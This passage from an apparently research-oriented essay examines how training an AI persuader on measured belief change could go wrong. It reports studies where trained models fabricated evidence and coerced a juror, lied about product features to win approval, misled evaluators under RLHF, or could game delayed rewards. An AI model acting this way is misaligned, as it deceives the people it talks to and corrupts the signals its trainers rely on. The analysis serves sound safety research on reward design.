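Researchers can test whether listeners mean their answers by seeing whether they act on them. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants rated their support for a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs, and then talked with an AI for about seven minutes. Afterwards, they rated their support again and could sign the petition with their name and email address. A control group talked with an AI about a neutral topic such as recycling.

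The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. But the versions of the AI that changed people's stated support most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first study, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

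These correlations are imprecise because there were so few conditions. A rough 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and from −0.6 to 0.8 in the second. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced (between 16.2 and 23.7 percentage points more than the control), which makes any correlation harder to detect. But other results support the idea that the two effects have different causes. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing stated support but the worst of the eight at getting signatures. In conditions where people said they had learned more, their stated support also changed more, but they were no more likely to sign.

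In the second study, stated support changed by only 0.15 standard deviations, but the petition received many more signatures. That is nearly the opposite of what polite agreement usually produces, which is a large change in answers and little action. The researchers think the results are better explained by who responded. Stated support changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. New facts can change an opponent's mind a little without leading them to sign, and a supporter may need only a reminder and a link.

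The gap is therefore better evidence that beliefs and actions have different causes than that people were insincere. Politeness could still have affected either measure. For example, someone who signs a petition minutes after a friendly AI asks them to may be doing it partly as a favour. A trainer using a truth-shift reward can't assume that the persuader with the highest survey gain will also change behaviour most, even if every answer is sincere.

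In a related study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people had typed conversations with either an AI or a human without being told which. On a 100-point scale, elite competitive debaters moved people's political opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

In the last experiment, everyone received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more and those who talked with the AI gave 21.3 pence more. Giving up money is stronger evidence of persuasion than moving a slider on a survey. But participants had received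 the money from the researchers only minutes earlier, and their conversation partner had just asked them to donate it, so they may have given partly to avoid seeming mean.

In the opinion experiments, AI seems to have persuaded people more by being informative than by being pleasant. When the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', it lost its advantage over debaters they had coached. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by 6 or 7. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. But the researchers had instructed those models to persuade with information and didn't reward them for moving the slider. Such a reward could teach a model to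 rely on something else.

The researchers also surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about opinions. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 but was still detectable, and they argue that people who had only said what researchers wanted to hear would not show an effect months later. This is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but the 11 points that disappeared might have been politeness or sincere changes that faded, and the survey results don't show how much was due to each. The researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

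### Asking in ways that reduce the error

The simplest precaution is to have something other than the persuader ask the questions. The second survey can appear on a separate page in plain language, with a truthful statement that the persuader can't see the answers during the conversation. The trainer can't honestly promise that the answers will have no effect on the AI, because the AI learns from them. The evidence on whether privacy helps is mixed. de Quidt and colleagues cite two studies in which anonymity changed how generous people were and one in which it made little difference. The trainer should also give no reward for any conversation in which the persuader mentions the survey, although this won't stop the persuader from charming people in other ways.

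Researchers often try to hide what a survey is for. A trainer could make the important question less conspicuous by asking about ten statements before and after a conversation that concerns only one of them. But a listener who has just spent ten minutes talking about trees will notice the question about trees. Mummolo and Peterson think disguises are often unnecessary in survey experiments, and some disguises involve deceiving people. Here they would probably make little difference, good or bad.

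Reversed wording works well against acquiescence. The trainer gives half the listeners the statement that most of a tree's dry mass comes from the air, and the other half the statement that most of it comes from the soil. Suppose a persuader has moved belief 2 points toward the truth and made people 6 points more inclined to agree with anything. Agreement with the first statement rises by 2 + 6 = 8 points. Agreement with the second rises by 6 − 2 = 4 points, which is a move away from the truth. The average gain toward the truth is (8 − 4)/2 = 2 points, which is the actual change in belief.

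Politeness doesn't cancel in this way. A listener who wants to please the persuader knows which answer it argued for and can give that answer under either wording. If style B adds 7 points of politeness, both halves show a gain of 9. Comparing the halves therefore shows the trainer whether people have become more agreeable in general, but not whether they are being polite to the AI.

The two versions also need to be free of other cues. In Roush and Sood (2026), *An Unclear Gap*, people judged the same small falls in unemployment and inflation less favourably when the question mentioned the party they opposed. The differences ranged from 5.2 to 9.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, as large as the whole reported gain from style A or B, even though nobody had tried to persuade these people. A persuader that linked a claim to the listener's party during the conversation might produce a similar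 shift without changing the survey.

A control conversation can measure politeness if it gives people a position to be polite about. A friendly chat about recycling, like the control in the petition studies, accounts for the effects of answering twice and of general goodwill toward AI, but it doesn't give people such a position. A closer control would be an assistant that states the answer about trees in the same pleasant style but gives no reasons. If 7 of style B's 9 points remain without the reasons, the explanation contributed only 2. Subtracting all 7 somewhat understates the change in belief, because some people will sincerely believe the bare statement. The trainer also has to build a new control whenever the persuader's style changes. This method is therefore more useful for occasional checks than for computing the reward.

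The trainer can also borrow de Quidt and colleagues' method for these checks. On the second survey, the trainer could tell some listeners that the researchers expect answers to rise after the conversation, and tell others that they expect answers to fall. The gap between the two groups' average answers measures how strongly this persuader's listeners respond to a hint. If the gap grows during training, the persuader may be making people more eager to please. The true answer lies between the two averages only if the survey's hint is stronger than everything the persuader has hinted. Nobody can guarantee that after the persuader has had thousands of attempts at hinting during training.

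Listeners have less reason to answer out of politeness when they would lose something by it. Asking them to sign a petition or donate money doesn't suit a question about trees, but a trainer can pay them for accurate answers. Mummolo and Peterson mention an earlier experiment in which bonuses of about 25 cents halved the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions, so much of that gap was apparently not sincere disagreement.

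Suppose listeners receive £1 minus their Brier loss in pounds, so that they do best on average by reporting what they believe. After style B, a listener who started at 40 believes 42 but reports 49. By the formula used earlier for a persuader's expected Brier loss, this exaggeration costs them (0.49 − 0.42)² = 0.0049 pounds on average, or about half a penny. The trainer would have to raise the bonus from £1 to about £20 to make the same exaggeration cost 10 pence. Because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, payment discourages large polite lies much better than small ones, and small ones are enough to decide between styles A and B.

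Payment also gives listeners a reason to copy the AI. Suppose the explanation alone would leave a listener at 42, but they think the AI is right nine times in ten. Reporting 90 instead of 42 raises their expected payment by (0.90 − 0.42)², or about 23 pence. That answer is sincere, since it is what they would bet on, but the 23 pence they expect to gain by deferring is far more than the half penny that the payment scheme costs a polite listener.

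The trainer can avoid this by rewarding the persuader when the listener correctly answers a transfer question, such as the one about the burning log. The listener then has no answer to copy and no hint of which one would please the persuader. They could still look it up, so the trainer would have to limit the time or watch them work. This method also doesn't measure the listener's belief about the original statement, and it gives no reward for a good explanation of trees if the listener doesn't see the connection to the log.

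## Measuring too soon after the conversation

Even a sincere change of mind can wear off within weeks. A trainer who surveys listeners a few minutes after the conversation rewards the persuader equally for lasting and temporary changes.

Suppose a persuader has two tactics for talking about trees. In tactic A, it describes a thirty-tonne oak condensing out of thin air, repeats that image in every message and adds two dozen facts about forests. In tactic B, it asks the listener to guess how much soil a potted willow uses up in five years, tells them what van Helmont found, and works out with them where the rest of the tree must have come from. *Retention* is the share of the immediate change in belief that remains at a later survey.

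| Tactic | Gain after the conversation | Retention after a month | Gain after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 points | 20% | 2.4 points |
| B | 8 points | 70% | 5.6 points |

Tactic A scores 4 points higher than tactic B when the reward is computed immediately, but 3.2 points lower when it is computed after a month. A persuader that switches from B to A therefore raises its immediate reward by half but reduces the lasting gain by more than half.

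Tactic A does well on the early survey because listeners still have the oak in mind. A phrase they have just read five times feels familiar, and people easily mistake familiarity for truth. Some listeners may just be repeating the last thing the AI wrote. A month later, listeners have forgotten most of the facts, and the picture of the oak doesn't help them work out the answer again.

Some evidence suggests that selecting for immediate belief change favours making many claims quickly. In the opinion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when held to a human pace, and the faster version moved opinions 4.2 points more. The researchers don't know why. Each claim may add something, or listeners may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, an impression that could fade along with the details.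 *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that when open-source models' replies were chosen at each turn for their predicted immediate effect on beliefs, the number of claims rose by about one per conversation.

The trainer may not have to wait a month to see that tactic B is better. If each tactic loses a constant share of its remaining effect every day, their effects are equal after just under ten days, at about 7 points each. A survey after one week would still show a larger effect for tactic A.

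### The conspiracy dialogues

The best-known evidence that an AI conversation can change beliefs for months comes from a study of 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) asked each participant to describe the theory in their own words, along with the evidence that had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo summarized this in one sentence, and the participant rated how likely that sentence was to be true, from 0 to 100.

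Some participants then discussed the theory with the model, which had read their reasons for believing it and had been told to talk them out of it. The others talked with the model about firefighters, the American medical system, or whether they preferred cats or dogs. The conversations had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Then everyone rated the statement again.

In the first study, with 774 people, belief fell 16.8 points more among those who discussed their theory than in the control group (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 19.7). About 27% of the discussion group ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A second study with slightly different questions found an effect of 12.3 points. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 claims from a sample of the conversations as true.

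The researchers contacted participants from the first study again after ten days and two months. Belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation. The estimated difference at two months was 0.03 points, with an interval from −2.2 to 2.3. Belief in other conspiracy theories, which the AI hadn't discussed, had fallen by about 3 points on average and was still down about 2.5 points.

Costello and his co-authors think the change lasted because participants had seriously considered the arguments. Psychologists call this the "central route" to persuasion, and expect it to change beliefs more durably than emotional appeals or superficial cues. If Costello's group is right, an immediate survey does little harm as long as the persuader argues from evidence that people think through. But nobody had trained their model on the second survey. Such training could move a persuader away from arguing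 this way if another method changed people's ratings more.

### Follow-ups that found fading

Fact-checks have a much poorer record. In survey experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, people in the United States and Great Britain read four articles correcting false claims, such as that antibiotics cure the disease. Belief in the claims immediately fell by about 30% in the American sample and 45% in the British one. By the next survey, roughly one month later in the United States and two in Britain, the effect was no longer detectable. Given the intervals around the estimates, at most about a quarter of the initial effect remained in the American sample and a third in the British one. Reading the articles in two separate rounds had no detectable extra benefit.

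Many experiments on AI persuasion end with a survey taken right after the conversation. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative conversations, acknowledges that its ratings can't distinguish a lasting change of mind from temporary compliance. Experiments that surveyed people again later have found widely varying results.

*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (Corbett and Tangen, 2025) adapted the conspiracy experiment to myths about psychology, such as the idea that we use only 10% of our brains. Of the 375 people recruited, some talked with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet about the myth they believed most strongly, some read a textbook-style passage about it, and the rest had a neutral chat. The table gives the average belief in the myth, on a scale from 0 to 100, among people who completed every survey.

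| Group | Before | Right after | 10 days | 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI conversation | 91 | 52 | 50 | 57 |
| Textbook passage | 93 | 62 | 64 | 66 |
| Neutral chat | 89 | 85 | 78 | 75 |

Only about 55% of the effect remained after two months, when the gap between the AI conversation and the neutral chat had shrunk from 33 points to 18. The first row alone gives a figure of nearly 90%, since belief fell by 39 points and was still down by 34 two months later. That figure is too high because belief also fell by 14 points in the neutral group, where nobody had argued against the myth.

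The drift in the neutral group is probably regression to the mean, since the researchers had picked each person's highest-rated myth. It would show up slowly because people asked again within half an hour can remember their earlier answers. Some people may also have looked up the answers because they were asked about the same myths four times. Whatever the cause, a trainer who wants to measure retention needs a control group at the later survey as well as the first two.

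Corbett and Tangen conclude that the AI and the textbook converged, because the difference between them was no longer statistically significant at two months. But in their table, the difference is about 10 points right after the session and about 9 points two months later. The experiment was probably too small to show whether the AI's advantage had faded.

The results of a trial on vaccination against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, are closer to tactics A and B. According to *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025), 15 days later both a chatbot and standard health materials had made parents more willing to have their children vaccinated. After 45 days, only the materials still had an effect, although participants had rated one version of the chatbot as more empathetic. Neither increased the number of parents who reported that their child had been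 vaccinated.

Results on climate scepticism also differ. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (2026) cites one experiment with ChatGPT in which about 36% of the effect remained after a month, and another in which the effect was gone after two weeks. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* reports the second experiment and describes its effects as small to begin with. A small effect can become too small for a survey to detect without disappearing.

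In the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk to 1.9 points after a median of ten months, or 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect shrank even more, from 7.3 points to 0.4, or 5%, even though the AI's long, rapid messages may have given people less time to think of objections, which could have made its effect fade faster. But with so little left in either case, the difference between 14% and 5% is weak evidence about which kind of persuasion lasts longer.

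At the other extreme, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) followed 400 people after conversations meant to make them humbler about their own knowledge, and found that the full effect remained after 14 days. But two weeks is a short follow-up, and humility isn't a belief that other people will argue against.

### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how long the researchers waited. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. If the remaining effect kept shrinking by 60% every month, only about a ten-thousandth of the original would be left after ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. The two studies used different models and issues, but together they suggest that most of the loss happens early. If so, a trainer might learn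 most of what matters from a survey after a week or two.

How long a change of belief lasts probably also depends on the subject. People who change their mind about immigration or a new virus will soon hear the other side again, and the volume of pandemic news may have overwhelmed the fact-checks. Someone who gives up a theory about the moon landings may not hear anyone defend it for months. Hardly anyone argues that trees are made of soil, so a person who has learned otherwise is more likely to forget the explanation than to be argued out of it.

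Another difference is that the AI in the conspiracy study answered each person's own reasons, while everyone who saw the fact-checks read the same articles. The myth experiment gives some support to the idea that this difference matters. By the same calculation, about 38% of the textbook's effect remained after two months, compared with 55% of the AI's. The vaccination trial is evidence against it. Corbett and Tangen suggest that conversation may sometimes work by making a correction feel clear and easy to follow, which people take as a sign that it is true. That feeling would not last unless the listener had also understood the explanation.

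None of these experiments varied the subject, the delay and the style of argument separately, so we don't know how much each contributes. But if people can retain anywhere from none to nearly all of a belief change, depending on the study, a trainer has little reason to assume retention is the same for every tactic a persuader might learn.

### What waiting costs

The reward could be computed from the later survey, but training would then be very slow. Wei and colleagues trained their prosecutor for a hundred steps, which would take more than eight years with a month's wait at each step. A trainer could instead run many thousands of conversations at once and make a few large updates a year. Each update would then be based entirely on conversations with a single old version of the persuader, and the trainer would not learn how listeners respond to the updated version until the next round.

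The later answers are also noisier. In the earlier example, survey noise had a standard deviation of 10 points per answer, or about 14 for the change between two answers. The trainer then needs about 100 conversations with each tactic for the 4-point difference in immediate gains to reach two standard errors. After a month the difference is 3.2 points, and listeners' beliefs will also have moved for unrelated reasons. If those movements have a standard deviation of 20 points, the trainer needs about 470 conversations with each tactic to reach two standard errors, or about 670 if 30% of listeners don't come back.

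Measuring later also makes it harder to tell which message changed the listener's belief. A trainer who surveys the listener after every message can see which one did. A survey a month later gives only one score for the whole conversation, so a good explanation gets the same credit as the small talk around it.

Outside events can make a bad persuader look good. If a popular documentary about forests comes out in June, everyone who talked about trees in May will score better on the later survey. The trainer can still compare the May conversations fairly with each other, but to compare May's persuader with April's, the trainer has to subtract the change in a control group from the same month.

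A delayed reward can also be gamed, because it reinforces anything that keeps the right answer in someone's memory until the survey. The persuader could put the answer in a rhyme, warn listeners that the same question will come up again next month, or ask them to set a reminder or come back for another chat. Spaced repetition is a good way to teach, so the trainer can't simply forbid it, but a listener can memorise an answer this way without understanding it.

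### When people don't come back

A fading effect can look permanent when people drop out before the follow-up. Suppose a conversation moves 50 of 100 listeners by 24 points and has no effect on the other 50, so the average gain is 12. A month later, those who moved have lost half their gain, and the average across all 100 is 6. But if only the 50 who moved answer the follow-up, their average gain is 12, and a trainer who compares it with the original 12 will see no fading.

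| Who answers the later survey | Average gain | Apparent retention |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6 points | 50% |
| All of the convinced and half of the others | 8 points | 67% |
| Only the convinced | 12 points | 100% |

In the last row, the effect does not seem to have faded, even though everyone who changed their mind has moved halfway back to their original view. The people who leave may well be the unconvinced, since they have just spent ten minutes being told they are wrong.

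The trainer can correct this error by comparing the same people at both times, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The convinced listeners gained 24 points at first and have kept 12, so their retention is 50%. But this comparison doesn't help if people skip the later survey because of something that happened after the conversation. Suppose all 100 listeners gained 12 points, and a month later half have kept the whole gain and half have lost it. If those who lost it have also lost interest in trees and don't answer the survey, the people who do answer gained 12 points and still have 12. The trainer then measures 100% retention and can't tell from their answers that the true figure is 50%.

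A more cautious method is to assume that everyone who is missing has gone back to their original belief. Costello and colleagues did this and still found an effect of 12.7 points. They counted 14% of people as missing, though their description of the methods gives about 32% for the two-month survey. If 32% had gone back completely and the rest had kept the full 16.8 points, the average would be 11.4, about two thirds of the original effect. Dropout therefore can't account for most of their result. They also report that the people who left had started with much the same beliefs as those who stayed, but how far each group had moved by the end of the conversation matters more here.

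Dropout from the control group can distort the result just as much. In the myth experiment, 20% of the neutral control group were missing after two months, compared with 11% of those who had talked with the AI about their myth. If the missing control participants were mainly people who had stopped believing the myth, the AI's lasting effect was smaller than it appears.

The cautious method, which counts missing people as zero, gives the persuader a new reason to be charming. Suppose two persuaders both leave people with a lasting gain of 5.6 points, but 60% of one's listeners return and 90% of the other's do. Their average rewards are 3.4 and 5.0. A persuader could raise its return rate by being good company, or by ending on a puzzle and promising the answer next time.

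### Substitutes for waiting

To avoid the wait, the trainer can follow up some early listeners, fit a model that predicts their final answers from the transcript and the immediate survey, and then use its predictions as the reward. The choice of early signs matters a great deal, and engagement may be a poor one. Corbett and Tangen found that people rated a neutral chat about pets or firefighters as more engaging than the textbook passage (82 against 75 out of 100), although only the passage taught them anything about their myth. A better sign might be whether a listener can already answer a new question, such as the one about the burning log.

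Any such sign can lose its value once the persuader is rewarded for producing it. Suppose that listeners who put the explanation in their own words tend to remember it. The prediction model will then give high scores to conversations where this happens, and the persuader can get those scores by asking everyone to repeat a sentence back. The trainer would have to keep following up with new listeners and refitting the model, and the persuader could still exploit the model's mistakes between refits.

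Simulated hindsight uses a model to simulate what happens after the conversation, so there is no need to wait for the real outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to advise simulated shoppers. For instance, a shopper might want a television with 8K resolution, and only the assistant could see which of three sets had it. The shopper scored −1 for buying a product without the feature they needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

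When shoppers rated the assistant right after the conversation, their satisfaction rose during training while their actual score fell below zero. The assistant had learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Liang and colleagues had another model simulate what happened after the purchase, and showed this to the shopper before asking for a rating. Both satisfaction and the actual score then rose. In a separate online study, people also made better choices with the assistant trained on these hindsight ratings.

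This works because the simulated outcome, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, doesn't depend on the assistant's sales talk. Liang and colleagues point out that a trainer can leave the conversation out of the simulator's input, so that the assistant gains nothing by misleading the simulator. How much a listener will remember, however, depends on what the persuader told them. A simulator that predicts memory therefore needs the conversation as input, and the persuader can learn to write conversations that the simulator rates as memorable.

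The trainer could keep that independence by simulating the results of a decision the listener makes, instead of what the listener will remember. The listener might decide how to look after a potted apple tree, and a simulator that had never seen the conversation could work out how the tree would do over five years. This would catch a persuader that left the listener thinking trees don't need nitrogen from the soil. But the listener would still make the decision minutes after the conversation, so the reward wouldn't reflect what they would have forgotten a month later.

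The last option is to follow up a random subset of listeners. If the trainer surveys one in ten and multiplies their gains by ten, counting everyone else as zero, the average reward is correct but individual rewards are very noisy. A lasting gain of 5.6 points becomes a reward of 56 in one conversation out of ten and zero in the other nine. A steadier method rewards every conversation with its predicted gain and uses the subset to correct the average prediction error for each tactic. Suppose the model predicts lasting gains of 6 points for tactic A and 5 for tactic B, but the follow-ups average 2.4 and 5.6. The trainer then subtracts 3.6 from A's predictions and adds 0.6 to B's, which gives B the higher average reward.

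Following up with only a subset of people saves money but not time, and the trainer can spend the savings on larger payments and several reminders to reach nearly everyone in it. Ninety answers from a hundred people are usually more informative about retention than five hundred from a thousand, because dropout can distort them less. The trainer has to choose the subset after the conversation ends. If the trainer chooses people beforehand and asks them for a phone number, they may mention it to the persuader, which could learn to explain things carefully to them and use tactic A on everyone else. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained learned to treat as few as 2% of users differently, based on hints no more obvious than that.

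## Reaching a true belief by false or coercive means

A persuader can use lies to lead a listener to a true belief that the listener holds sincerely, with suitable confidence, and still holds a month later. The truth label determines what the listener should believe but doesn't limit the methods the persuader uses.

Suppose a persuader raises a listener's belief in the statement about trees from 0.40 to 0.80 in each of three conversations. In the first, it invents an experiment in which botanists grew a birch in a sealed chamber and measured how much carbon dioxide disappeared. In the second, it describes van Helmont's willow but leaves out that the result fits water as well as air. In the third, it tells the listener that every educated person accepts the statement and that their answer should be at least 80%. Each conversation earns 0.40 on the linear formula. In a fourth, the persuader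 explains photosynthesis properly but raises the listener's belief only from 0.40 to 0.70. This earns 0.30, which is below the group's average of 0.375, so the update makes proper explanations less likely.

No published experiment seems to have measured how often a persuader trained on a truth-shift reward behaves this way. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers trained or told to argue for an assigned side.

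### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei and colleagues' courtroom game is well suited to catching lies because each trial has a fixed list of evidence that an auditor can compare with the prosecutor's speeches. The researchers used 1,221 cases from 1674 to 1913, training on 1,121 and testing on the other 100. They told the prosecutor to be honest about what it presented. They told the juror, which couldn't see the list, that the prosecutor might hold evidence back but that whatever it revealed was true.

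A neutral juror started at 0.5, while a stubborn one started at 0.1 and was told to demand overwhelming proof. With stubborn jurors, a hundred training steps raised fabricated claims from about one per game to more than six. By then, the smaller of the two main models was fabricating claims in nearly every game against a stubborn juror and in 73% of games against a neutral one.

In one case, two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes. A constable had watched one of them, David Gutteridge, unlock a back room, and had found the clothes under the bed there. The trained prosecutor's first speech relied mostly on this real evidence and brought a stubborn juror to 0.45. In its second speech, it made up a confession in Gutteridge's handwriting and surveillance video from a pub, neither of which was on the list. The case dates from 1913 or earlier, before any London pub had surveillance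 video. Gutteridge may well have been guilty. If he was, and the trainer had labeled the case that way, the prosecutor would have received a truth-shift reward for the forged confession too.

Another model audited the speeches for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which the researchers classed as misaligned. Some distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence or misquoting a real item. Others are coercive, such as threatening the juror, speaking as if for the court, misstating the burden of proof, or telling the juror what to believe, as when a prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was now over 90%. Training for belief shift raised the number of different misaligned strategies per game by more than a quarter.

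Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 conversations with a stubborn juror to find which strategies were associated with success, allowing for the strength of each case and for differences between models and instructions. Misquoting evidence, dictating the juror's belief and inventing facts were among the strategies most closely associated with a high final probability. But so were logical argument and setting an early reference point for the juror to judge from. The prosecutor could therefore also earn the reward by legitimate means, but the reward did not favour them. These correlations don't establish how much the inventions helped to persuade the juror, because a prosecutor that invents a witness may also argue well in the same speech.

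In the test mentioned earlier of whether the prosecutor recognised its own fabrications, the researchers collected 100 invented claims from each model at the start, middle and end of training, and asked all three versions about each set. Claims invented later in training were easier to recognise as false, but later versions were worse at recognising the false claims in any given set. Every version also did worse when asked during a trial, in the role of prosecutor, than outside it.

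Wei and colleagues added practice at spotting fabrications to the training, which should have helped if the prosecutor lied because it couldn't tell that it was lying. The models became almost perfect at spotting fabrications but used about as many misaligned strategies per game as before. Being able to identify a false claim when asked evidently doesn't stop a model from writing one.

### When the persuader has to argue for the truth

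The prosecutor argues for conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Under a truth-shift reward, it would gain reward for this only when the label was "guilty". It would lose reward for framing an innocent person, which is a large part of what is wrong with its behaviour, but not for framing a guilty one.

A persuader on the side of the truth may also have less need to invent evidence, since there is usually more real evidence for true statements than for false ones. But fabrication was most common with the stubborn jurors, whom the real evidence didn't easily move, which suggests that the persuader might still fabricate with such listeners. A truth-shift reward would often involve them, because many important truths are surprising. The Brier and log gains compared earlier are also largest for moving people who are badly wrong.

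Models that learn to fabricate claims in one setting can also do so in another where the purpose is harmless. Wei and colleagues took models trained in the courtroom and, without further training, had them play a nutritionist who encourages a patient to improve their energy levels. The models fabricated substantially more claims than before the courtroom training.

Two features of the experiment probably exaggerate the problem. The juror was told that everything it heard was true, whereas ordinary listeners are not and might be suspicious of a newly discovered confession. The juror was also a language model, which may not respond as people do. The persuaders were small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, though a version with 14 billion behaved similarly.

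### Persuading people with less accurate claims

Experiments with people have found a similar but milder loss of accuracy. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports three studies, run between December 2024 and May 2025, in which 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. The studies covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers measured the change in people's agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, and used an AI with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

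They trained for persuasion in two ways. First, they fine-tuned models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations. Second, they trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. The persuader then wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and the person saw the one predicted to be most persuasive. This second method selects from replies the persuader would have written anyway, so it searches for persuasive wording much less thoroughly than the reinforcement learning in the courtroom game.

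| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 percentage points |
| Choosing replies by predicted effect | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |

The first two rows are for open-source models. In the third, OpenAI had changed the model's training in ways it didn't disclose. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but with the newer GPT-4o it also reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%.

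*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* estimates that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. The most persuasive combinations made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6, 16% of them inaccurate. People therefore heard about seven inaccurate claims in a conversation instead of about one.

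The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also did not predict persuasion across all conditions once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The errors probably arise because a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones. If so, a truth-shift reward would reinforce long lists of facts, errors included, and a trainer could remove the errors without losing much persuasion. False evidence may matter more in the courtroom, where one forged confession can settle a theft case, than in an argument about immigration, which no single fact settles.

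### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Most political opinions have no truth label. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* comes closer to the case of a truth-shift reward, because most of the theories people chose were probably false. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. An AI fact-checker rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100.

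| Version of GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | Average accuracy (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 | 70 / 79 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 77 / 89 |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 | 90 / 91 |

In the first two experiments, the model moved people about as far when it argued for a theory as when it argued against one. Participants also rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting a theory, and came away trusting AI more. But in the first experiment, large shifts were more common toward the truth, with 16% of people moving 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 8% when it argued for it.

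The instruction to be accurate made the model less persuasive only when it argued for a false belief. One reason is that in about 15% of conversations the model failed to make the case it had been assigned. It often began by promoting the theory, then ended up arguing against it as it listed accurate facts. Even when the model kept to its assigned side, its effect was about two thirds smaller than the standard version's.

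A persuader can also use false claims when it argues for the truth. When the model argued against a theory with its safeguards removed, one in ten of its claims scored below 40 for accuracy, even though the researchers had not rewarded it for changing people's beliefs.

Accurate claims can mislead too. The model told to be accurate still raised belief in conspiracy theories, apparently by picking suggestive facts and leaving out their context, which psychologists call paltering. Belief rose by 8.2 points even in the most accurate quarter of its conversations. A fact-checker who takes claims one at a time would find little to object to in those conversations or in the willow story at the start of this section, where every sentence could be correct. The courtroom audit wouldn't have caught it either, since a prosecutor in that game may choose which evidence to reveal.

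### The dispute about training on approval

These results may make it seem easier than it is to establish whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that it does. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval. In one task, a model answered questions about a story and argued for its answers. Training made it better at convincing human evaluators, but not at getting the answers right. The paper reports the same pattern when the model wrote computer programs.

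Other researchers later examined the code and found that the model giving the rewards never saw the story, while the model in training saw only the opening. They estimated that the opening was too short to answer the question in nearly nine cases out of ten. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, but it could still learn to sound right. The researchers reran one version of the experiment with the full story, a newer model and instructions to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 50% in the original to about 70%, and the misleading pattern disappeared.

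But the pattern also disappeared with the newer model and instructions when the story was cut short again, although accuracy then stayed close to guessing. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result, which seems to depend on details of the model or the instructions whose effects nobody has separated.

Wen's group replied that the restrictions were deliberate, because people who rate answers often have no time to read a long article. They added that they had neither asked for deception nor rewarded it directly. The critics accept that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, but doubt that this experiment measured how strong the incentive is in normal training. The critics did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the programming task.

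A truth-shift reward avoids part of this problem, because the trainer knows the right answer and a persuader loses reward by convincing people of a wrong one. But the listener, much like the model that wasn't given the story, can't check the argument they hear. The persuader may also be able to identify a statement as true without being able to explain why, especially if it has memorised the labels. It can then offer little beyond a bare assertion, and an invented reason will often move the listener further. Giving the persuader good sources on each statement would at least make honest explanation possible.

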